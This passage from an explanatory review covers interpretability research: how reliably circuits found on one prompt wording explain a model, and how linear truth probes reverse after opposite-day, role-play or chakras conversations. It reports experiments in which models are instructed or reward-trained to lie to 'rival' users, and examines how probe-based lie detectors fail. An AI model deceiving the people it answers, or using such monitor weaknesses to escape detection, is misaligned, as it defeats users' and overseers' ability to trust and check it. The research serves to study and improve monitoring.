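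Friedman and colleagues also tried putting all the attention on the highest-scoring token. This simplified version matched the original model on new patterns but did slightly better on deeper nesting, so anyone using it to predict the original's failures would have expected too few.

The researchers repeated the test with larger models trained to predict the next character in Java code. When they simplified one attention head at a time, the resulting model agreed with the original more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The gap was widest for a head that seemed to be an induction head. When that head kept 16 of its 64 directions, the simplified model agreed with the original on 75% of predictions of repeated words in Java, but on as few as 61% in the other languages. Agreement was not clearly lower on more deeply nested Java code, perhaps because human-written code contains other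 clues about which bracket comes next.

Including the new kinds of data when choosing the directions might narrow these gaps. Friedman and colleagues doubt this would always close them, because the method keeps the directions along which queries and keys vary most. A model may depend on a direction along which they vary little, and the simplification would discard that direction even if the data included every relevant case.

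## Circuits found on one wording of a task

A simplified attention head can match the original on familiar text but behave differently on new text, and circuits carry the same risk. Researchers run a small part of the network, called a circuit, with the rest blocked, and claim that it explains how the model does some task. The claim usually covers the task in general, but the evidence comes from one dataset, often built from a few sentence templates.

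### How the search works

Circuit discovery treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and an edge connects each node to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges, and models with seven or eight billion parameters have about a million. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, describe the usual procedure, which comes to this:

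1. Collect prompts for the task, and pair each with a corrupted version that no longer points to the answer.
2. Score every edge on every prompt by how much the output changes when that edge carries its activation from the corrupted version.
3. Average each edge's scores over all the prompts.
4. Keep the edges with the highest averages, for example the top 5%.
5. Run the model on new prompts with only those edges active, and measure how much of its behavior remains.

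Averaging an edge's scores across prompts hides differences between the prompts. An edge that scores 0.8 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest averages 0.4, the same as an edge that scores 0.4 on all of them, and no later step in the procedure distinguishes the two.

Testing a million edges one at a time would take too long, so most methods estimate the scores from gradients, which measure how fast the output responds to a small change in an activation. Edge attribution patching (EAP) multiplies the gradient by the change in the edge's activation between the original and corrupted prompts. A more accurate variant, EAP-IG, uses the average gradient over several points between the two inputs.

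Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, point out a flaw in that average. Suppose an edge's activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first half of the path, where the gradient is 2, then stays at 1 in the second half, where the gradient is 0, so the edge changes the output by 2. EAP-IG multiplies the total change of 1 by the average gradient of 1 and gets 1. Their method, CEAP, multiplies the change in each half by the gradient in that half and gets 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2. Across several samples of prompts from the same dataset, CEAP's circuits agreed with one another at least as well as EAP-IG's.

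### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the full model:

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(G) − m(∅))

Here m measures how strongly the output favors the right answer over a wrong one, G is the full model, C is the circuit running alone, and ∅ is the model with every edge ablated. Suppose the full model favors the right answer by 5 points and the fully ablated model by 1. A circuit that favors it by 4 points has a faithfulness of (4 − 1) / (5 − 1) = 0.75. A circuit that favors it by 6 points scores 1.25, and one that favors neither answer scores −0.25.

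A circuit that scores 1.25 is no better than one that scores 0.75, because both miss the model's behavior by the same amount. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer, such as GPT-2 Small's copy suppression head. Without that head, a circuit may do better than the model on tasks that involve copying.

The score becomes unstable when the denominator is small. Wu and colleagues found that, on one sentence, a circuit with 31 edges missed a perfect score by 0.27, while a larger circuit missed it by about 80. They attribute such extremes to prompts where the full model's preference hardly changes between the original and corrupted versions.

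A circuit's score also depends on what replaces the activations outside it. *CircuitKIT* (2026) reports twelve circuits from several model families that all scored at least 0.91 in a patching test. When zeros replaced everything outside the circuit, the scores ranged from 0.24 to 1.00.

### The indirect object circuit

The field's standard example is a task in which a model names the recipient of a gift. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", the model should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. In 2023, Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 attention heads for this task in GPT-2 Small.

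At the second "John", some of the heads detect that this name has appeared before. Inhibition heads at the end of the prompt read that signal and make later heads, called name movers, attend less to "John". The name movers attend to the remaining name instead and copy it to the output. The circuit's algorithm is to find all the names, discard any that repeat, and output the one left over.

Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, tested the circuit on prompts where this algorithm should fail. They inserted "Mary was happy" before the last sentence, so that both names repeat and none is left over. A longer variant also adds "Mary sat on a bench". In the table, faithfulness is the circuit's preference for "Mary" divided by the model's.

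| Appearances of "Mary" | Model's preference | Circuit's preference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model got worse as "Mary" appeared more often, but it still ranked the right name higher about 89% of the time when "Mary" appeared twice. The circuit stayed almost perfect on prompts its own algorithm can't solve.

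Nainani and colleagues traced this to the way researchers test circuits. In the original prompts, the second "John" is the only word whose path to the repeat-detecting heads matters much, so the circuit includes no such path from other words. To run the circuit alone, researchers replace the activity on every path outside it with averages. In the new prompts, the second "Mary" should also reach those heads and make the model partly suppress "Mary", but this replacement blocks its path. The heads detect only the repeated "John", so the circuit always suppresses "John" and answers "Mary". The team calls this S2 hacking, where S2 is the second appearance of the subject, "John".

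The effect is clearest in one inhibition head in layer 8. The head attends about equally to the second "John" and the second "Mary" in the full model, but in the circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

Adding ten edges from the second "Mary" made the circuit a better explanation of the model, though worse at the task. Its preference for the correct answer fell from 2.722 to 1.621, for a faithfulness of 0.765. The longer variant needed twenty extra edges and reached a faithfulness of 0.778. Both new circuits used all 26 of the original heads, and the researchers found no other heads worth adding.

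They conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. That seems right for the list of heads, but less so for the algorithm, which has no rule for choosing between two repeated names. Part of the choice may depend on a head in layer 2 that attends mainly to whichever name came first. The circuit also doesn't carry over to other models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) reports that previous-token heads matter most for this task in Pythia 1B, while inhibition heads matter most in OLMo 1B.

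### Two tasks in one circuit

Nainani and colleagues began with a known circuit and changed the prompts. Rai and colleagues tested the discovery procedure, giving it prompts they knew required different mechanisms. One of their mixtures combined additions such as "10 + 50 =" with an entity-binding task, in which the prompt lists the object in each of several lettered boxes and the model must name the object in one of them. Each time, they kept the top 5% of edges in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

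| Prompts used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The circuit found for each task fails on the other task's prompts, but a circuit of the same size found on the mixture of tasks works on both. Of the edges in this mixed-task circuit, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the box circuit, and 2% in neither. The procedure had joined two mechanisms, and a researcher who saw only the final scores would have no reason to suspect this.

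The mixture doesn't have to be even. For GPT-2 Small, the researchers mixed indirect object prompts with repeated sequences. Once the indirect object prompts made up 30% of the data, the joint circuit was 88% as faithful on them as a circuit built for them alone. But a mixture doesn't always produce a circuit that works on both tasks. With plain EAP, the circuit from the even mixture of additions and boxes scored 0.71 on addition and only 0.08 on boxes.

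### Testing 136 pairs of wordings

A dataset for a single task could be a mixture of the same kind. To find out, Rai and colleagues wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing details such as the number of names, the order of the names, or which of eight listed boxes the question asked about. They then took pairs of variants that differed in one respect, found a circuit on each, and tested both circuits on both variants.

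A circuit from variant i fails to transfer to variant j if it is clearly less faithful there than j's own circuit:

f(Cⱼ on j) − f(Cᵢ on j) > noise floor

The noise floor accounts for chance variation in which test prompts were used. For each variant, the researchers drew two random samples, with replacement, from its 200 test prompts and computed the same circuit's faithfulness on each. They repeated this 2,000 times and set the floor at the 95th percentile of the differences. A failure had to exceed the larger of the two variants' floors. The table adds up the results for GPT-2 Small, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

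| Task | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Repeated sequences | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One of the largest losses came from Qwen2.5-7B on lists of eight boxes. On questions about the last box, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on first-box questions scored 0.27. The last-box circuit showed no loss on first-box questions, scoring 1.22 compared with 0.80 for the first-box circuit. (The study's main text gives 0.93 instead of 0.80, which comes from the full results.)

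Test-set noise can't explain these results. Of the 272 one-way tests on the 136 pairs, 100 failed. If the circuits were equally good, noise should have made about one test in forty fail, or roughly seven.

The meaning of the failures is less clear. Rai and colleagues suggest that when a circuit transfers in only one direction, one mechanism may contain the other or the two may partly overlap. Sometimes the search may have produced a poor circuit. In Qwen, the circuit found on lists of three boxes scored 0.41 on its own prompts, while circuits found on other list lengths scored between 0.82 and 1.55 on those same prompts. A circuit that weak will fail on most variants regardless of how the model does the task.

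The researchers' main evidence is the seven pairs that failed in both directions, but these vary in strength too. In one of them, the last-box circuit scored 0.96 on questions about the third box, against 1.08 for that variant's own circuit. The rule counts this as a failure, although 0.96 is closer to the full model. In another pair, one direction exceeded the noise floor by only 0.6 percentage points. The most convincing case is the change from names to labels such as "Person X" and "Person Y" in the indirect object task, which broke the circuits in both directions in all three models.

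### Templates with separate circuits

Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts for a task, written in several templates, found a circuit for each prompt separately, and compared the circuits. One task was subject-verb agreement, in which "The book on the table" calls for a singular verb and "The books on the table" for a plural one. In GPT-2 Small, the templates for this task fell into two groups, and circuits shared many edges within a group but almost none across groups. Circuits for the indirect object task and a third task also differed between templates, in both GPT-2 Small and Pythia-160M. This agrees with the ACC++ result that GPT-2 Small uses different signals depending on which name comes first.

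Wu and colleagues conclude from this that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can word the task in endlessly many ways. For the same reason, they argue, nobody can be sure what an intervention will do under a new wording. In one example, they patched in a circuit found on one sentence to encourage plural verbs in another, but the model shifted toward singular verbs.

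As a possible remedy, they also tested a method some researchers use to make circuits smaller, which is to train models with most of the weights forced to zero. This might push a model to handle every template with the same parts. As the weights became sparser, circuits for different templates overlapped more, but so did circuits for different tasks. On one of the two coding tasks tested, the two increases were similar. The model may just have been reusing its few remaining parts for everything.

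Wu and colleagues are more pessimistic than the evidence warrants. Endlessly many templates don't require endlessly many circuits, and the agreement templates in GPT-2 Small formed only two groups. If new templates kept falling into known groups, a short list of circuits could cover the task. Their claim that there is no principled way to tell which templates will share a circuit is better supported. They suggest redefining a task as the set of prompts that use the same circuit. Rai and colleagues have much the same goal and try to find those sets automatically.

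### Grouping the prompts first

Their method, data-driven circuit discovery, adds a grouping step before the averaging. The version they tested works like this:

1. Score every edge on every prompt, as usual, but don't average.
2. For each prompt, mark the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score. The prompt becomes a long list of ones and zeros.
3. Compress each list to 20 numbers with principal component analysis.
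4. Sort the prompts into groups with k-means, a standard algorithm that puts each item in the group with the nearest average.
5. Run ordinary circuit discovery on each group.

Suppose a model has four edges, whose scores are 1, 1, 0, 0 on half of the prompts and 0, 0, 1, 1 on the other half. Averaging over all the prompts gives every edge the same score. Grouping prompts with matching scores before averaging recovers two circuits with two edges each.

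The method formed seven groups from a mixture of indirect object prompts and repeated sequences in GPT-2 Small, and no group contained both tasks. The circuits from the sequence groups scored near zero on almost all of the indirect object prompts.

Grouping prompts by edge scores was less reliable within a task. On the seven pairs of variants where circuits had failed to transfer in either direction, it put all of the indirect object prompts, and 87% to 99% of the box prompts, into groups dominated by one variant, compared with the 50% expected from random assignment. In four of these seven pairs, the resulting circuits clearly worked on different variants. Splitting the prompts at random produced some separation of this kind in two of the seven. On the other 129 pairs, grouping by edge scores was not consistently better than splitting at random.

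The method would also be harder to use on an unlabeled dataset. The usual rule for choosing the number of groups split single-task datasets too finely, so the researchers used the number of prompt variants, which they knew because they had written them. They also leave open how to assign a new prompt to a group and how to describe a group whose members have nothing obvious in common. The method can therefore sort the prompts a researcher already has, provided that the edge scores reflect how the model processes them, but it doesn't resolve the concern about unseen templates.

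### Different edges, same computation

Two circuits can have different edges and still do the same thing. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, show this on a copying task in which the model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then later sees A B C and must predict D. They varied only how common the tokens were in the training data, and extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models. Edges found only with rare tokens also helped on common ones, and vice versa, although the circuits looked specialized and those for rare tokens were larger. In every model but the smallest, a core of edges shared by most of the token-frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches returned different edges even when the tokens were equally common.

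The team calls this phantom specialization. To check that their tests could detect real specialization, they trained small transformers to either copy from the prompt or answer from memory, depending on a cue. In six models where ablation had confirmed that the two rules used different parts of the model, the tests found differences in both the circuits' edges and what the circuits could do.

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) report an even more extreme case in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They searched for a second indirect object circuit in GPT-2 while penalizing any edge that the first one had used. Both circuits chose the right name every time and shared 96 of 2,351 edges, or 4.1%. Twenty searches without the penalty, differing only in their random starting points, found circuits with just 20 edges in common.

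Some of this variety arises because the circuits only had to rank the right name above the wrong one. When the researchers used a related method and required each circuit to match the model's whole output distribution, the lowest overlap between runs rose from 6.4% to 34%.

The smallest circuit that Chen and colleagues found has only three edges and is right 86.7% of the time. It goes from the input through the first feed-forward block to head 7 in layer 10, the copy suppression head, and then to the output. It probably works because the head, with nothing to direct its attention, attends evenly to every word and lowers the score of "John" twice as much as that of "Mary". In the full model, that head works against the right answer, so a circuit can evidently do a task in a way that the model doesn't.

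Overlap also depends on the scoring method. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) found that two scoring methods gave circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23 (shared components divided by all components in either circuit), while one of those methods gave circuits for different tasks with an overlap of 0.56. Small changes in a circuit's edges may not matter much in practice. In *CircuitSteer* (2026), circuits from different random draws of examples overlapped by 0.58 to 0.77, but the steering vectors built from them had cosine similarities of 0.90 or more.

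This weakens the case of Wu and colleagues, which relies mostly on overlap, more than it weakens the transfer tests. In Rai and colleagues' own data, overlap was a poor guide to whether circuits transferred. Median overlap was 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways, 0.55 for those that transferred one way and 0.45 for those that failed both ways, while circuits from two halves of the same variant's data overlapped by 0.58. In Llama, the circuits for adding two numbers and three numbers overlapped by only 0.36, yet each worked on the other's task as well as that task's own circuit. If the first-box and last-box circuits in Qwen were similarly interchangeable, the first-box circuit should not have fallen to 0.27.

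The argument still has two gaps. First, the bootstrap varies the test prompts but keeps the circuit fixed, so the noise floors don't account for the chance that a new search would have found a circuit that transfers better. Second, a failed transfer shows that a circuit doesn't hold under the new wording, but it doesn't establish that the model uses another mechanism. If a model has ten partly redundant edges for a task, the search might keep only five, which are enough for easy prompts but not for harder ones that need all ten.

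Arithmetic errors are another way to check whether circuit differences are only noise. In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models the same problems in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87.4% for digits, 36.4% for English, 17.9% for Spanish and 6.8% for Italian, and overlap with the digit circuit fell in the same order. Models whose English and digit circuits overlapped more were also better at the English problems (correlation 0.75). When a problem in words barely engaged the digit circuit, the model almost always got it wrong. Pure noise wouldn't predict these errors, although a simple measure of the model's uncertainty predicted them as well or better.

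### Every subset of twelve neurons

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, November 2026) separates uniqueness from transfer through exhaustive testing. For each question, Yavuz chose 12 influential neurons and intervened on all 4,096 possible subsets.

In Qwen3-0.6B, setting the 12 neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right capital city by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. The result also held for rephrased questions. But replacing the neurons' activations with those from questions about other capitals changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same on every question. The preference depended on the neurons, but there was no sign that they carried information about any particular city. The usual control, a comparison with random neurons, would not have shown this on its own.

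The second experiment used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?", whose answer is Scar. When Yavuz patched in activations from "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the model's preference shifted to Simba. Patching all 12 neurons caused this kind of shift for 10 of 11 questions in each of Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, and for 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B.

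The full group was rarely necessary. Four neurons were enough to change Qwen's preference on the Lion King question. Among the questions where the full group worked, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the preference on 3 of 10 in Qwen, 7 of 10 in Llama and 7 of 8 in Gemma. Such pairs of subsets were much more common when the model's original preference was weak, though Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong preferences after seeing some of the data.

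These groups nevertheless transferred well to other phrasings of the same question. The subsets with the largest effects on one phrasing also had the largest effects on the others, with rank correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. On different questions, the same neurons typically moved the preference by 9% to 18% of its original size, compared with 152% to 189% on their own question. So an explanation can still work when the question is reworded, even if it is one of several that work. The test was mild, though. It used at most three short phrasings per question in models of under two billion parameters, and none of the rewordings was as disruptive as replacing "Mary" with "Person X".

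## Why a truth probe can reverse when the context changes

A truth probe is a linear probe fitted to separate true statements from false ones. In some contexts it scores false answers above true ones, which is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use it as a lie detector. A circuit that fails on a new wording usually stops explaining the model, which is less misleading.

### A factuality direction in Gemma 3

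In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) worked mainly with Google's Gemma 3 27B. To keep a probe from succeeding just by scoring "Yes" higher, they had a language model write yes/no questions and then rewrite each one so that the opposite answer was correct. They removed ambiguous questions by hand. Some questions were generic, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space, and others concerned the topic of a particular conversation.

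Gemma processed each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers recorded the activations at the answer. This let them score answers that the model would not have given itself. They fitted a logistic regression to 90% of the generic questions to separate correct answers from incorrect ones, and its weight vector is the factuality direction. To summarize how well the direction works in a given context, they used a margin:

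margin = Σ [ φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻) ], summed over the questions q

Here a⁺ is the correct answer, a⁻ is the incorrect one, and φ is the probe's score before it is converted to a probability. Suppose the correct answer "No" scores 3 and "Yes" scores −2, so the question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, the question adds −3 instead. Raising both scores by the same amount doesn't change the margin, so a negative margin means that the order of the answers has reversed, at least on balance across the questions.

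### Opposite day

The researchers first fitted the direction on questions with no earlier text. They then tested it after a short scripted exchange in which the user announces that it is opposite day and the model gives two wrong answers. One of these is that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun. The direction separated correct from incorrect answers cleanly before the exchange, but the separation weakened after the announcement and reversed after the wrong answers. A direction fitted to ethical questions also reversed. Both reversals appeared in Qwen3 14B too, with noisier results.

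The probe may have been detecting whether an answer is the one the model is supposed to give, rather than whether it is true. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so in an ordinary prompt these are the same answer. A probe fitted only on such prompts could be detecting either property.

Lampinen and colleagues therefore refitted the probe on a mixture of ordinary and opposite-day prompts, labeling answers in both by whether they were factually true. The new direction had to separate true answers from false ones whether or not the instructions called for true answers. They used it for the rest of their main experiments.

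### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

They then put two longer conversations before the questions, as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about a model's own consciousness. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

The margin on generic questions stayed roughly the same throughout both conversations, but the margin on questions about the conversation's topic became negative. The consciousness result depends on an answer key that some people would dispute, because it treats denying that the model has conscious experiences as factual. The chakras conversation was partly meant to test less ambiguous cases. The table shows how often Gemma's own answers were correct.

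| Questions about | No earlier text | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

The probe reversed on the same topics where Gemma had begun to answer incorrectly. A monitor based on it would have labeled the false answers about chakras as true, yet it would still have passed a test on general facts.

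The reversal occurred whether or not Gemma wrote the conversation itself, and the results were similar in both cases. It appeared around layer 25, as soon as factuality became reliably readable, and persisted through the later layers, so it wasn't an accident of the layer chosen.

Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without truth labels, did no better. It looks for a direction along which the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of held-out generic questions correctly. After a long conversation, many of those 70 did worse than chance even on generic questions.

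### Role-play

The size of the change depended on the role the model had played. In two other conversations, the model wrote a science fiction story at the user's request. A story about a civilization inside the sun had very little effect on questions about the sun. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious had a somewhat larger effect, but still a much smaller one than the conversation about consciousness.

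In another script, two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the factuality scores moved back and forth depending on which side the model was arguing. When the researchers added to the chakras conversation an exchange in which the model criticized its earlier replies, the margin on chakra questions recovered much of the way but did not rise above zero. Unexpectedly, the margin on generic questions shrank at the same time, while accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

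Lampinen and colleagues conclude that the representations change to fit the role the model is playing, an interpretation they prefer to a change in its beliefs. The quick changes of side support this interpretation, since real changes of belief would be unlikely to reverse every turn. The effect also seems to depend on model size. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed a similar but somewhat weaker effect, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little, perhaps because it is worse at using a long context.

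The study covers only a few conversations and concepts, because each conversation needs its own questions. The researchers read the activations after the answer, so they couldn't easily test whether the factuality direction influences what the model says. In a separate experiment, steering at an earlier token had opposite effects before and after the chakras conversation. The researchers also can't rule out that asking the question changes the model's role, and they don't know what mechanism produces the reversal.

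### One probe with two possible meanings

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the ambiguity that opposite day exposed, using a game in which every relevant quantity is known. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. It replies with a letter, using a code that changes at random from trial to trial. In the trial below, K means 1 and L means 0.

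| | User is an ally | User is a rival |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 1 | 1 |
| Expected answer | 1 | 0 |
| Expected letter | K | L |

Suppose a researcher fits a truth probe on ally trials, where the model has no reason to lie. The true value and the expected answer are the same in every trial, so labeling the trials by either one produces the same probe. The researcher therefore can't tell from these data which of the two the probe detects. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing.

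The two readings predict opposite results on rival trials, where the true value is the opposite of the expected answer. A probe that tracks the expected answer will therefore rank those trials in exactly the reverse order of truth.

A similar ambiguity occurs in ordinary sentences. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, fitted probes to statements like "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones like "The city of Paris is not in Australia." In layers 4 to 10 of Llama-3.1-8B, the probes were nearly perfect on the affirmative statements but had an AUROC near 0 on the negated ones. An affirmative statement was true exactly when the city and country matched, while a negated statement was true exactly when they didn't. The early layers may have represented only whether the two matched. By the middle layers, probes fitted in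 the same way worked on both kinds of statement.

### Why the two AUROCs add up to 1

Take a probe fitted on ally trials and apply it to rival trials. Let s₁ be its score on a random rival trial where the true value is 1, and s₀ its score on one where the true value is 0. As a truth probe, it has

AUROC(truth) = P(s₁ > s₀) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The expected answer is 1 on exactly those rival trials where the true value is 0. As a probe for the expected answer, it therefore has

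AUROC(expected answer) = P(s₀ > s₁) + ½P(s₁ = s₀)

The AUROCs for truth and for the expected answer add up to 1, because every pair of scores has s₁ > s₀, s₀ > s₁ or s₁ = s₀. Suppose two trials with a true value of 1 score 0.2 and 0.4, and two with a true value of 0 score 0.3 and 0.9. In only one of the four pairs, 0.4 and 0.3, does the trial with a true value of 1 score higher, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the expected answer.

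This is true of any such probe, regardless of what happens inside the model. An AUROC of 0.006 for truth is equivalent to an AUROC of 0.994 for the expected answer, so by itself it isn't evidence that the model has hidden or lost the truth.

### Fitting on allies and rivals together

The two labels are no longer identical once the fitting data include rival trials labeled by the true value. Jayabahu compared probes fitted on ally trials with probes fitted on both ally and rival trials. Some of the models had learned from rewards to deceive rivals, while others were only instructed to. The table gives final-layer AUROCs for truth on held-out rival trials.

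| Model | Rivals answered falsely | Probe fitted on allies | Probe fitted on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, rewarded (average of three runs) | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded | 100% | 0.056 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, instructed | 93.7% | 0.019 | 1.000 |
| Gemma-2-9B, instructed | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewarded, other settings | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral-7B, rewarded | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

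The models in the last two rows had learned to give every rival the same value, which is wrong about half the time. Their ally-fitted probes did not reverse. So aliasing is consistent with both readings and doesn't force a probe to read the expected answer. Different models produced probes that fit each reading.

In four of the reward-trained models, the directions of the mixed-fit and ally-fitted probes had a cosine similarity of 0.53 to 0.59 at the final layer, so one isn't the reverse of the other. A linear probe can't compute the true value from the expected answer and the user's role alone, because the true value is their exclusive-or. The activations must therefore contain further information about the true value.

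That something may be only a copy of the value stated in the prompt. In the reward-trained Gemma model, the mixed-fit probe was already perfect by layer 4. Jayabahu therefore tried a version in which the model must infer the bit. For example, one queue holds 74 items and another holds 21, and the bit is 1 if the first holds fewer. In a Gemma model instructed to deceive, the mixed-fit probe stayed at chance through layer 16 and later rose to 1.000, which is hard to explain by copying. But three attempts to train a model to deceive rivals about an inferred bit failed, so it is unknown whether the most striking result in the table would hold when the bit must be inferred.

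Mixed fitting also gave the probe about twice as many examples. Jayabahu didn't compare the two methods with equal amounts of data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Mixed fitting also requires labeled lies, which a developer who hasn't yet caught a model lying may not have.

### Refitted and frozen probes

Jayabahu found a second problem, which arises when researchers compare contexts. They can fit a new probe in each context or use one frozen probe throughout. If refitted probes give different results, the activations or the probes may have changed.

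Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 15 system prompts telling it to deceive rivals, and fitted a probe on ally trials under one of them, the reference prompt. On rival trials under the other 14 prompts, this frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000. Refitted probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, which alone would suggest that some wordings reverse the representation of truth.

Under one of the prompts, both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the same rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986. Further testing on ally trials would not have revealed this difference. The model's behavior did not predict the refitted score either. Under two prompts, the model deceived rivals about 80% of the time, but the refitted scores were 0.998 and 0.080.

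Frozen probes can do worse than refitted ones. When Jayabahu froze mixed-fit probes from the game with a stated bit and applied them to the version with an inferred bit, their AUROC fell as low as 0.282 in the reward-trained Gemma model. Probes refitted on the new task reached 1.000.

The choice matters even more when training has changed the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained models extensively to play historical figures. In Llama 3.3 70B, refitted probes gave lower scores to modern truths that the character's era would have rejected, but a frozen probe did not. The training had rotated the truth direction, and its average cosine similarity with the original was only 0.40. Here the model's behavior supported the refitted probes, since the model denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before.

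### Why mixed fitting did not prevent reversals in conversation

Refitting a probe with opposite-day examples is a form of mixed fitting. Mixed fitting worked in Jayabahu's game, where the test trials came from the same task as the fitting data. Lampinen and colleagues tested their probe on conversations unlike anything in its fitting data, and it reversed even with mixed fitting.

Aliasing offers a possible explanation. Mixed fitting separates truth only from the alternatives that disagree with it somewhere in the fitting data. Consider a question whose true answer is "No":

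| Context | True answer | Expected answer | Answer the character believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier text | No | No | No |
| Opposite day | No | Yes | No |
| Chakras conversation | No | Yes | Yes |

The opposite-day examples rule out a probe that tracks the expected answer. But someone playing opposite day still knows the truth, so the true answer and the character's belief agree throughout the fitting data and differ only in the chakras conversation. This is consistent with the role-play interpretation, although Lampinen and colleagues didn't test it.

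*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) directly tested probes on characters with false beliefs. It gave three models system prompts for 15 characters, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. It then placed both a true and a false answer after the same character prompt and tested whether a probe could rank the true one higher. The result was more encouraging, although many earlier probes, including several designed to detect deception, did poorly.

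Their own probe was fitted on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical symbols, and on yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. In Llama 3.3 70B, this probe had an AUROC of 0.976, compared with 0.885 for a similar probe fitted without those questions. Its AUROC was at least 0.900 in all three models.

The team tested what the other probes had been detecting by asking for answers in square brackets, then comparing a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. The probe fitted without the wrong-answer questions had an AUROC of 0.105, so it had mostly tracked whether the answer followed instructions. The new probe scored 1.000, partly because truth conflicted with following instructions in its fitting data. But none of those data involved a character with false beliefs.

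One of the three models was Gemma 3 27B, in which Lampinen and colleagues saw reversals, so the choice of model can't explain the difference. Von Klinski and colleagues tested only a single question and answer after a one-line character description, and left long conversations for future work. They also read the activations at the end of the reply instead of at "Yes" or "No", and used different facts for fitting.

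Sturgeon and colleagues likewise found that character prompts had little effect. Under a detailed prompt, Llama 3.3 70B reliably claimed to be figures such as Darwin, but the truth probe still placed claims Darwin would have believed, such as that an invisible aether carries light waves, close to other false claims. Up to 32 question-and-answer pairs about the character's life also made little difference. The probe did register a large shift in models that had become broadly harmful after training on narrow, bad data, so the small effects weren't simply due to an insensitive probe.

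Those 32 pairs make it less likely that a long exchange in character is enough to reverse a probe. In the chakras conversation, the model also asserted the kind of claims the questions were about, while the pairs contained only biography. This difference may explain the reversal, but testing that would require varying it alone.

These results don't settle what the models know. Gemma's weights didn't change during the chakras conversation, and the model still answered most of the same questions correctly outside that conversation, so the knowledge was still stored somewhere. It is less clear whether the activations still contained that knowledge as Gemma answered within the conversation. The factuality probes were fitted on generic questions. A probe fitted on chakra questions within the conversation might have recovered the truth, or it might have found only the character's opinion.

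Jayabahu's result shows that the true value remained readable while the model lied, but not that the model used that information or believed it in any richer sense. When Jayabahu added the mixed-fit direction to the reward-trained Gemma model's activations, at most 2 answers in 1,000 became truthful.

### Text that should not affect the truth

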